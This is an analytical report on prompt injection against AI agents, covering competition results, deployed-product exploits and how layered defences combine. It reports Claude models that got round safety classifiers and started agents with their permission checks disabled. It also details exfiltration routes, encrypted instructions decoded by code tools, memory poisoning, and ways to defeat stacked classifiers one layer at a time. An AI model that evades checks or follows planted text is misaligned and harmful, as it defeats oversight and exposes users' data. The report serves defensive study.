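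An attacker who publishes a tool can write instructions into its description, which an agent reads to learn when to use the tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, hostile instructions appeared in 22 per cent of MCP servers (programs that supply tools to agents) and 26 per cent of agent skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs). These are shares of the flagged components, so they do not show how common hostile tools are overall. Ox also found that 82 per cent of the MCP servers were malicious from the first version it observed, so a check for suspicious changes would have had no clean version to compare them with.

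Injected text can also persist in an assistant's memory. Greshake and colleagues got a mock assistant to save planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, then followed the planted text again. A screen that checks only new web pages and emails would miss text that comes from the assistant's own storage. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, planted text can take effect weeks later, though so far researchers have demonstrated the technique more often than attackers have used it.

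### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues used a three-week competition to measure how often indirect injection works when hundreds of people try it. Gray Swan ran the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Anthropic proposed the competition and one of its models performed best, but the website gave the models random names for each participant, which made it difficult to favour or spare a particular company.

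Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation and had one place to insert text, such as an email or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action related to its current job. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The attack also had to stay concealed. Code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model judged whether the final reply revealed the attack. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the first, so the successes recorded in those seven were not shown to be concealed.

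The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and against Gemini in all 37.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that also passed the concealment check. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those passed the check, giving the 8.5 per cent. For Opus 4.5, 23.7 per cent of harmful actions passed, so its 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator worried about stolen money or data, since the loss is real whether or not the user notices.

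More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success rates was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its safety more than its general ability does.

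They also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which worked 4.3 per cent of the time. The best strategies for email and other tools mostly differed from those for coding or operating a graphical interface, so a detector trained on attacks from one setting may miss those from another. But some attacks were very general. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant submitted every version of it. A detector could easily learn to recognise that template, but only after someone had found it.

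### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models also worked on many of the others, but attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on robust ones.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success rate when rerun |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
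| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% on other models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL (open-weight) | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks exploit faults that better-trained models no longer have. But how the attacks were selected could produce much of the same pattern. Only 44 attacks in the rerun had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. They all came from the minority of scenarios in which any attack on it had worked, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model. Participants also reused successful attacks on other models, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the transfer rates.

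Whatever the cause, the result means that an attacker who does not know which model will read a page can develop the text against the most robust model available and expect it to work on many others. It also makes a strong model's resistance to attacks collected from weaker ones poor evidence of safety. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks from small open models failed on GPT-5, which fits the same pattern.

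### What the permissive rules do to the rates

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, knew exactly which tool call to aim for, and got immediate feedback. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice has to guess what else the assistant will read and what its tools are called. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as a measure of how often real attacks succeed.

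Other conditions lowered the rates, however. Attackers had to conceal the result and could not build up an attack over several turns. The rates are also averages across all participants, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information could therefore do better than the published average.

How much the extra information matters depends on the target. Anthropic, whose own tests are similarly permissive, argues that real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is more convincing for a company's private agent than for a product anyone can subscribe to and study. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low success rate matters when agents read thousands of outside texts a day. But the number of breaches also depends on how many of those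 texts are hostile, which cannot be measured in a competition.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025, both the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully prevented. David C, writing for the Centre, doubts it because language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

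OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says security is hard to guarantee, but that it can lower the risk by finding attacks first. Its automated attacker tests each candidate injection on a simulated agent and reads the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI's post gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much this helped.

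Anthropic has since reported steep falls in attack success rates. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time in coding, 7.14 per cent in computer use and 31.5 per cent in a browser. The rates for Opus 5 were about 90 per cent lower in all three. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The browser rate reached zero only with two added layers of protection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, whose headline omits that condition.

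Progress is uneven. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time in the same browser test, but only 0.45 per cent of the time in coding. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used, the breach rate within 15 attempts was less than one percentage point lower for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. A large fall for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence about other products.

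Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader's comment on the post objects that the paper cited for the impossibility is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. This is a fair objection to "impossible", and *ASIDE* is one attempt at such an architecture.

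David C and OpenAI doubt that prevention can be complete, and the falling rates do not refute them, because no finite number of failed attacks can prove complete prevention. The practical disagreement is over how much access to give an agent that rarely fails. OpenAI hopes that users will one day trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague". Companies let employees handle invoices even though fraudsters sometimes fool them. But a text that fools one agent may fool every copy of it, while a single trick is less likely to fool every employee.

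Success rates for unauthorised actions also leave out attacks that stop an agent from working. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (July 2026) describes a defensive use of this kind of disruption. Tracebit, which sells decoys that alert companies to intruders, planted text in a mock company network to trigger the safety refusals of AI agents sent to break in. Across five models, the agents achieved at least one objective in 91 per cent of runs without the text and 15 per cent with it. An attacker could presumably use the same method to stop a company's assistant from processing invoices, and a test that counts only unauthorised actions would record the attack as a failure.

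## What has gone wrong in deployed products?

Researchers often test controls one at a time, or ask developers to switch off their extra filters, but a finished product combines several controls and gives its model access to real mailboxes and files. Since 2025, security researchers have published several cases in which attacks got past those controls. The best documented is EchoLeak, which Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025.

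### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when the employee asks about a related subject. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim used one email to make Copilot send private data to an outside server. The employee had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, but did not have to click on anything.

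The attack had to pass four controls.

| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI |
| Filter on links and images in the answer | Remove addresses outside the company | It recognised one way of writing a link but not another valid one |
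| Browser's list of approved image servers | Stop the page from contacting unknown servers | An approved Microsoft service forwarded requests to other addresses |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email included an instruction not to mention it |

Only the first of these is a trained classifier. Ravia blames its failure on a shortage of realistic training examples, although better training can do little when a hostile request reads like an ordinary one. The link filter and the server list were fixed rules that worked as written but did not cover the route the attack used.

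Data has also leaked from another product through an approved server. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an email assistant that could load images from a Google address. Google Forms uses the same address and stores the data it receives, so an attacker could collect private emails through a form. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's input, including earlier messages in the chat and any files it had retrieved. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips this kind of link, along with embedded images,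 from external content.

They also argue that strictly separating external text from trusted text could have blocked the attack, and suggest tags that tell the model not to obey the text inside them. This is too optimistic if tags are the only separation, because adaptive attackers have often got past such markings.

### Protection that came too late

In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product's search feature. The data-security company Varonis found that a link to a genuine Microsoft address could contain a search request, which Copilot would treat as an instruction as soon as the user clicked (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attacker's text arrived where the user's own words normally go, so marking retrieved documents as untrusted would not have helped.

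Copilot then searched the user's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that converted the answer into plain text, so that the browser would display the address instead of loading the image. But the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser, which displayed the answer as it streamed, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved server, whose image search then contacted the attacker's server.

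Varonis demonstrated the theft on an email's subject line, which may contain a login code. The company recommends making text safe when the browser displays it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, records no exploitation and says Microsoft has fully mitigated it.

A warning can also come after an agent has begun to follow a malicious instruction. Manus, an agent that can connect to its owner's Gmail account and other services, looks for instructions hidden in the material it analyses and notifies the owner when it finds a malicious one. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports on a test by the research team Salt Labs. Manus correctly flagged the first email the team sent, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to follow the planted instruction before a security mechanism interrupted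 it. They wondered what would happen if that mechanism failed to detect the attack.

They tried several disguises and eventually hid a short program in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the text, and it warned the owner only afterwards.

The program was a harmless test statement, which Salt Labs used to show that a stranger's email could run code where Manus does its work. TechRadar does not report that the team stole data or took over an account. The researchers disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and say it can no longer be exploited.

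### Entry points with weaker checks

A control can work well on one route into a product and be missing from another. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports such a case at a large retailer, which the security company Rein Security has not named for legal reasons. The retailer's assistant compares products and can fetch material from outside websites. A classifier was supposed to limit conversations to shopping, but the app checked the chat box more strictly than the ordinary search field.

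Rein Security says it used the search field to get hostile text past the classifier, learned about the assistant's internal instructions and tools, and then ran its own code on the system behind the app. The last claim is the most serious, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the retailer. Rein says it did not alter any production systems or look at other customers' data.

Repeating a request was enough to get past the safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot Personal, the version for individuals. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how the safeguards blocked the team's first attempt to send a user's name to an outside server. The repeated request worked because the safeguards covered only the initial one, according to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft's January 2026 updates fixed the flaw.

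A later attack on Copilot Personal avoided a different check. A link could fill in the message box, but the user normally had to press Enter before Copilot acted. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented link setting that removed this step. The researchers found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a message could not run automatically, until its explanations included the setting.

After one click, Copilot could search the victim's connected Gmail account and include what it found in a request to an outside server. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of it. The instructions stayed until the user deleted them from the memory settings, even if the user changed their password.

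Sources disagree about which product this attack affected. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) both describe what appears to be the same attack and name Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis names Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) states in a notice that the business version was not vulnerable to this attack. The difference matters to companies because the business version can search their internal files.

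Approval rules can have similar gaps. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could email its user without asking for approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that these emails could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened an email, the image request could send a private download link to an attacker.

### Filters that checked a different text

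A model can leak user data by acting on text that its filter never received, as happened with Grok, xAI's chat assistant. Grok can read web pages, run code and open web addresses. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a page containing encrypted instructions, the key and a request to decrypt them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool and followed them. It then opened an address that contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt in the conversation. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning.

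According to Adversa AI, input filters classify text without running any code, so this one received only meaningless characters. Adversa AI says Grok then gave the decrypted instructions more weight than text from a stranger's page because they appeared as the output of its own code. This is plausible, but Adversa AI could observe Grok only from outside. It also concedes that a weaker disguise might have worked against a particular product's filters, so the test does not show that the attack needed strong encryption.

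EchoLeak and Manus failed in similar ways. Copilot's link filter searched for one form of link while the browser accepted several, and Manus turned apparently meaningless text into a running program. Normalisation undoes only the disguises a programmer anticipated, but an agent with a code tool can undo many more because the attacker can supply the decoding method with the text.

One remedy is to screen the output of code as well as the original page. Adversa AI reports that its own product stopped the attack on a coding agent as soon as the decrypted text appeared, but the company sells that product and its report covers a single reproduction of the attack.

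The same method also worked on the output of Google's Gemini, which wrote forbidden material and encrypted it before the output filter could read it. Adversa AI found that this worked much less often by August 2026, but could not tell why. The lead researcher explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that Gemini did not leak data as Grok did because Gemini's code tool cannot reach outside websites.

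### Repairs, victims and missing numbers

None of these accounts identifies a victim. The table shows how long the flaws lasted after the researchers reported them.

| Case | Reported to the developer | Fixed | Evidence about victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft found no affected customers |
| SearchLeak | Date not published | By June 4, 2026 | Microsoft records no exploitation |
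| CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | Varonis knows of none |
| Grok | June 3, 2026 | Still open on August 19, 2026 | None reported |
| Manus | Date not published | Yes, date not published | None reported |
| Retailer | March 13, 2026 | Still open on July 16, 2026 | None reported |

Even a cooperative developer can be slow to fix a flaw. Microsoft, for example, took about eight months to fix CoSnitch after it was reported. xAI acknowledged the Grok report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two further messages in August.

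A lack of known victims is reassuring only if someone could have detected the theft. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, shows why detection is difficult. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. Providers can search their own records, which gives Microsoft's statements more weight than a researcher's. But Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory lists exploitation only as "No" and does not describe how the company checked.

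The researchers also have a commercial interest in these findings. Aim, Varonis and Adversa AI all sell protection for AI systems, and Ravia ends the account by recommending Aim's own guardrail. Rein Security said it did its project to show that checking only a model's inputs and outputs is not enough, so it was looking for a case that fitted this conclusion. Microsoft independently confirmed the flaws in its products by issuing advisories and repairs. The developers in the Grok and retailer cases have not confirmed those flaws, although Adversa AI published a video of its attack.

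Only the Grok case has a reported number of attempts. Cyber Security News reports about 20 attempts since June 2026, of which roughly 40 per cent succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 64 per cent, and it may have changed over the summer. Some attempts failed because of decryption errors, so those failures do not show that a safeguard worked.

The other accounts describe a successful attack but omit the number of failed attempts, and researchers have little reason to publish failures. These accounts can therefore show how a control fails, but not how often. A classifier that stopped 99 per cent of hostile emails and one that stopped 10 per cent could both have missed the email in EchoLeak.

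## How much does stacking several controls help?

The email in EchoLeak got past four controls in a row. Developers stack controls hoping that one layer will catch what another misses, which security engineers call defence in depth. How well this works depends heavily on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, the second layer catches 90 per cent of the attacks the first one missed, so only 1 per cent get through both.

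Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks defeat both layers, perhaps because they read like ordinary business messages, and that each layer misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so a test of either one alone would give the same score as before. But about 5.3 per cent of attacks now get past both, more than five times as many. In general,

share that passes both = (share the first layer misses) × (share of those that the second layer also misses)

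The second factor is 10 per cent in the independent case and 53 per cent in the other. To measure it, a tester has to run the second layer on the attacks that beat the first, because testing the two layers separately cannot measure it.

Extra layers do little about a shared blind spot, as the table shows for layers that each miss 10 per cent.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if errors are independent | If 5% of attacks defeat every layer |
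|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Even a weak link between the layers matters. If each layer misses a share *m* of attacks and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that passes both is

*m*<sup>2</sup> + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 10 per cent, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 1 to 1.9 per cent. The example with the shared 5 per cent has a correlation of about 0.47.

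Stacking also adds false alarms when any layer can block a request on its own. In the earlier threshold example, a screen at its high threshold caught 80 per cent of hostile requests and flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Two such screens with independent errors would miss 4 per cent of attacks and flag about 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. That is better than a single screen at the low threshold, which missed 5 per cent and flagged 1 per cent. But if half of each screen's misses are attacks that get past both, the pair misses about 11 per cent, and the single low-threshold screen catches more attacks.

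These percentages describe attacks drawn at random from a collection, but an attacker who finds a text that every layer misses can keep using it. The layers' failures are therefore likely to overlap more against a determined attacker than in a test with stored attacks.

### One layer for incoming text, one for outgoing actions

A developer can try to reduce the overlap by having the layers examine different things. In tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a probe and a text classifier made less similar mistakes than two text classifiers did. Anthropic applies a similar idea to agents by placing its two layers at different points in the loop.

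The first layer is a set of probes that inspect tool results, such as a fetched web page, before the model acts on them, and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. The second layer is a classifier that examines the tool calls the model writes and blocks those that look dangerous. Many of Anthropic's products use the probes, and some also offer a setting called auto mode, which adds the classifier.

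Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 claims that the two layers "fail independently". By design, an attack has to pass two separate checks, but the positions of the checks don't show whether their errors are statistically independent.

The two layers probably miss fewer of the same attacks than two text screens would, because an attacker can reword planted text endlessly but still needs a tool call to do the damage. If the goal is to delete a company's files, rewording the planted text may get it past the probes, but the command that deletes the files will look the same to the classifier.

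The invoice attack could still defeat both layers, because the request for copies and the email that sends them each look ordinary.

The model sits between the two checks and is itself a layer of defence, because it is trained to resist planted instructions. The first check also works partly through the model. Anthropic said in November 2025 that when the classifiers in its browser product detect an attack, they adjust the model's behaviour. An attack that is correctly flagged may therefore still succeed if the model does not respond properly to the flag.

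### What the probes added in coding

The Opus 5 card gives results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with and without the probes. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The test did not include the action classifier, and all the models in the table used extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, model alone | Scenarios breached, with probes |
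|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

For both Opus models, the probes removed about 70 per cent of the successful attempts. The number of breached scenarios also fell by about 70 per cent for Opus 5, but by only 35 per cent for Opus 4.8.

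The two measures differ because one success in 200 attempts is enough to breach a scenario. On Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded about 562 times in 8,000 attempts, an average of 24 per breached scenario. If the probes stop 70 per cent of those 24, about seven remain, and the scenario still counts as breached. On Opus 5, the attacker succeeded only about 45 times, an average of between three and four per breached scenario. Many of those scenarios may have had just one or two successes, so stopping 70 per cent could easily leave none.

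The pattern for Opus 4.8 was much the same with extended reasoning off. The attack success rate per attempt fell from 17.44 to 4.11 per cent, while breached scenarios fell from 38 to 26.

The rate per attempt is useful to an operator who expects an attacker to try once and move on, but the scenario count is a better guide to the risk from someone who can try 200 times. By that measure, Opus 4.8 remained vulnerable in more than a third of the test scenarios with the probes in place.

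Adding probes should not make a model easier to attack, yet the number of breached scenarios for Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11. This suggests how much these counts can vary by chance, so Sonnet 5's drop from 7 to 5 is weak evidence of an improvement. The drops for the two Opus models are larger and less likely to be due to chance.

It is less clear why the probes stopped so few attacks on Mythos 5, where successes fell only from about 36 to 33, and Anthropic offers no explanation. The model and the probes may share a weakness, so that the few attacks that beat a resistant model also tend to beat the probes. But the probes removed about 70 per cent of the successes against Sonnet 5, which was at least as resistant.

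Gray Swan had tuned the attacker on earlier models, so the attacker had little opportunity to search for texts that would get past both the new models and their probes. This probably biased the result in the stack's favour.

### A smaller effect in computer use

The probes helped less when agents operated a graphical interface. In Shade's 14 computer-use scenarios, with extended reasoning on, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, but the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight. For Opus 5, the share fell from 0.54 to 0.25 per cent, and the attacker breached one scenario with or without the probes.

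An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar problem when it ran as an agent with a graphical interface. The chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the safeguards may have protected only three.

A layer that blocks most otherwise successful attacks in one setting may therefore block less than a third in another. Text in a screenshot may be harder to inspect than text in a file, though Anthropic's card includes no test of this explanation. An operator who applies the coding figure to an agent that clicks through web forms would overestimate the protection.

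### Browser agents with safeguards off and on

Anthropic's browser results show the largest gains. The figures come from two different tests, so they are comparable within each row but not between Opus 4.5 and the newer models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 ran with extended reasoning on.

| Model and date of test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, alone and with safeguards |
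|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

Opus 4.8 faced attacks written by professional red-teamers, while Opus 4.5 faced an automated attacker that combined known techniques, so the fourfold gap between their results does not show that Opus 4.8 is four times as vulnerable. Both tests measure what happens once the agent has seen the attack. In the 2025 test, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, and in 2026 it chose environments in which the agent always views them. In ordinary use, an agent will never open many of the pages that contain hostile text.

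The November 2025 test also included an older set of safeguards, which reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. Each rate comes from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference could be chance. The same safeguards reduced successful attacks on two Sonnet models by about a fifth. Anthropic then improved the classifiers and how the model responds to their warnings, and the rate against Opus 4.5 fell to 1.4 per cent. An extra layer can therefore add almost nothing to a product for months, and only testing with and without it will reveal this.

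The 2026 figures with safeguards are for auto mode, which uses both layers. Opus 4.8's 0.08 per cent is one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, but zero breaches in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. Anthropic also does not state that the red-teamers practised against auto mode, and such practice would have made this a harder test of the two layers together.

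The comparison also overstates what a user gains by switching auto mode on, because Claude Cowork, the product in the test, runs the probes even when auto mode is off. Anthropic turned the probes off to measure the model alone, and published no browser results for the probes without the classifier.

Without those results, nobody outside the company can tell how much each layer contributed. Suppose the probes stop about 80 per cent of the browser attacks that would otherwise succeed, roughly what the improved safeguards did for Opus 4.5. That would cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 31.5 to about 6 per cent, and the action classifier would have to stop almost 99 per cent of the remaining attacks to reach 0.08 per cent. Either the classifier is extremely effective on these tasks or the probes have become much better.

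Anthropic could check its claim of independence by running the same attacks with neither layer, with each layer alone and with both. If the errors are independent, then among attacks that succeed with neither layer, the share that gets past both should equal the product of the shares that get past each one alone. A larger share would show that the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

At least one such blind spot seems to exist. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that Opus 5 ran untrusted code from the internet in six of ten trials with auto mode on, and that the safety classifier allowed it. The pseudonymous tester used the same set-up in all ten trials, so they reveal little about how common such failures are. But they make it hard to assume that the browser test's result of zero holds everywhere auto mode is used.

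### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Opus 5.5 may therefore depend less on the surrounding controls to block injections from web pages, but more on them to stop malicious users.

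Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists among the model's safeguards a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. The July card tested only the probes in this setting.

Earlier in September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. That benchmark measures the robustness of the model, not of the full stack of controls.

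The benchmark also doesn't compare OpenAI's models with safeguards off and on. In Anthropic's July results, two versions of GPT-5.6 failed within 15 attempts more often than Sol did: 30.4 per cent of the time for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna, compared with 20.0 per cent for Sol. These rates measure the models and filters together if the public services Anthropic used include filters, and the models alone if they don't.

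### A stack that looked perfect until someone attacked it as a stack

Most published attacks target a model, not a stack of controls, so a stack can do well against them without being strong. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *STACK*, using an open-source pipeline. The team comes mainly from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute.

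Their pipeline protects Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. Either classifier can block the exchange. The researchers required the classifiers to be smaller than the guarded model, as is usual in commercial products, to save time and money. They set the thresholds so that each version of the pipeline refused 15 per cent of harmless queries. They acknowledge that this is far too many for most products, so the test favoured the defence.

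The researchers first tried three existing attacks that do not adapt to the defence. Many versions of the pipeline did badly even against these. The best version used Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had built from the same base model and trained specifically for safety. On a set of harmful requests with no legitimate use, none of the three attacks ever succeeded against the Gemma 2 version.

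McKenzie and colleagues then used an attack designed for layered defences, which succeeded on 71 per cent of the same requests. An answer counted as a success only if the grader gave it the maximum score for harmfulness.

Developers who choose their tests by how well attacks work on an unprotected model can overestimate their defenses. In this result, the new attack did worse on the unprotected model than the strongest older one. A tester who therefore ran only the older attack against the full stack would have missed the more effective attack and recorded a perfect score for the defenses.

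The 71 per cent figure does not apply directly to commercial systems, whose classifiers are trained for the job and often much larger. McKenzie and colleagues also left out exchange classifiers because these read the prompt too, so one jailbreak could defeat both the exchange classifier and the input check. That is a real disadvantage, but Cunningham and colleagues found that an exchange classifier catches attacks that separate input and output checks miss. The shared weakness would have to be large to cancel that benefit, and McKenzie and colleagues did not measure it.

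### Why it matters whether an attacker knows which layer blocked a request

In the 71 per cent test, the attacker could tell whether the input classifier, the model or the output classifier had stopped each request. McKenzie and colleagues believe this was realistic, since users of Claude Opus 4's API could infer the same thing.

An attacker who learns which layer blocked a request can work on one layer at a time. Suppose one variation in 50 passes the first layer, one in 50 passes the second, and the two are independent. If the system reveals only that a request failed, the attacker must find a variation that passes both layers at once, which takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked the request, the attacker can get past the first layer in about 50 attempts, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 50 more. With three such layers, the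 attacker needs about 125,000 attempts without this information and about 150 with it.

Stacking controls loses most of its benefit if attackers can tell when they have beaten each one, even though each control is as strong as before. They can work on one control at a time, so the number of attempts needed for each is added rather than multiplied. Similarly, a combination lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who hears a click when each dial is right needs at most 30 tries.

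The calculation assumes that a change which gets past one layer will keep working while the attacker adjusts something else. This is less likely when a layer evaluates the whole exchange, because any new wording can change the result. The attacker then saves less effort than calculated, but still learns where to concentrate.

A system can reveal which layer blocked a request through its timing as well as, most obviously, through different error messages. An input filter usually blocks a request before any answer appears, while an output filter may cut off an answer that the user is already reading. Giving every refusal the same wording therefore hides only part of the information. Hiding it completely also hurts innocent users, who cannot tell whether to rephrase a question or give up.

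Keeping the open-source pipeline secret would not have stopped the attack either. In a second test, the researchers prepared their attack on a substitute pipeline that they could examine, then used it on the target without practising there first. The attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The drop from 71 per cent is not an exact measure of secrecy's effect, because the preparation differed in other ways too.

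The agent itself can also learn from a block. Anthropic reports that while it was using an unfinished version of Opus 5 internally, a classifier for proposed code changes wrongly blocked the agent's work. The agent decided to run the classifier itself to find out what had triggered the block and work around it. Anthropic later found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and the models were trying to finish a user's task. But calculations of how much stacking helps count the model as one more barrier, and in these cases it was helping to get past the others.

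## What slows the loss of protection, and which limits should not depend on a classifier?

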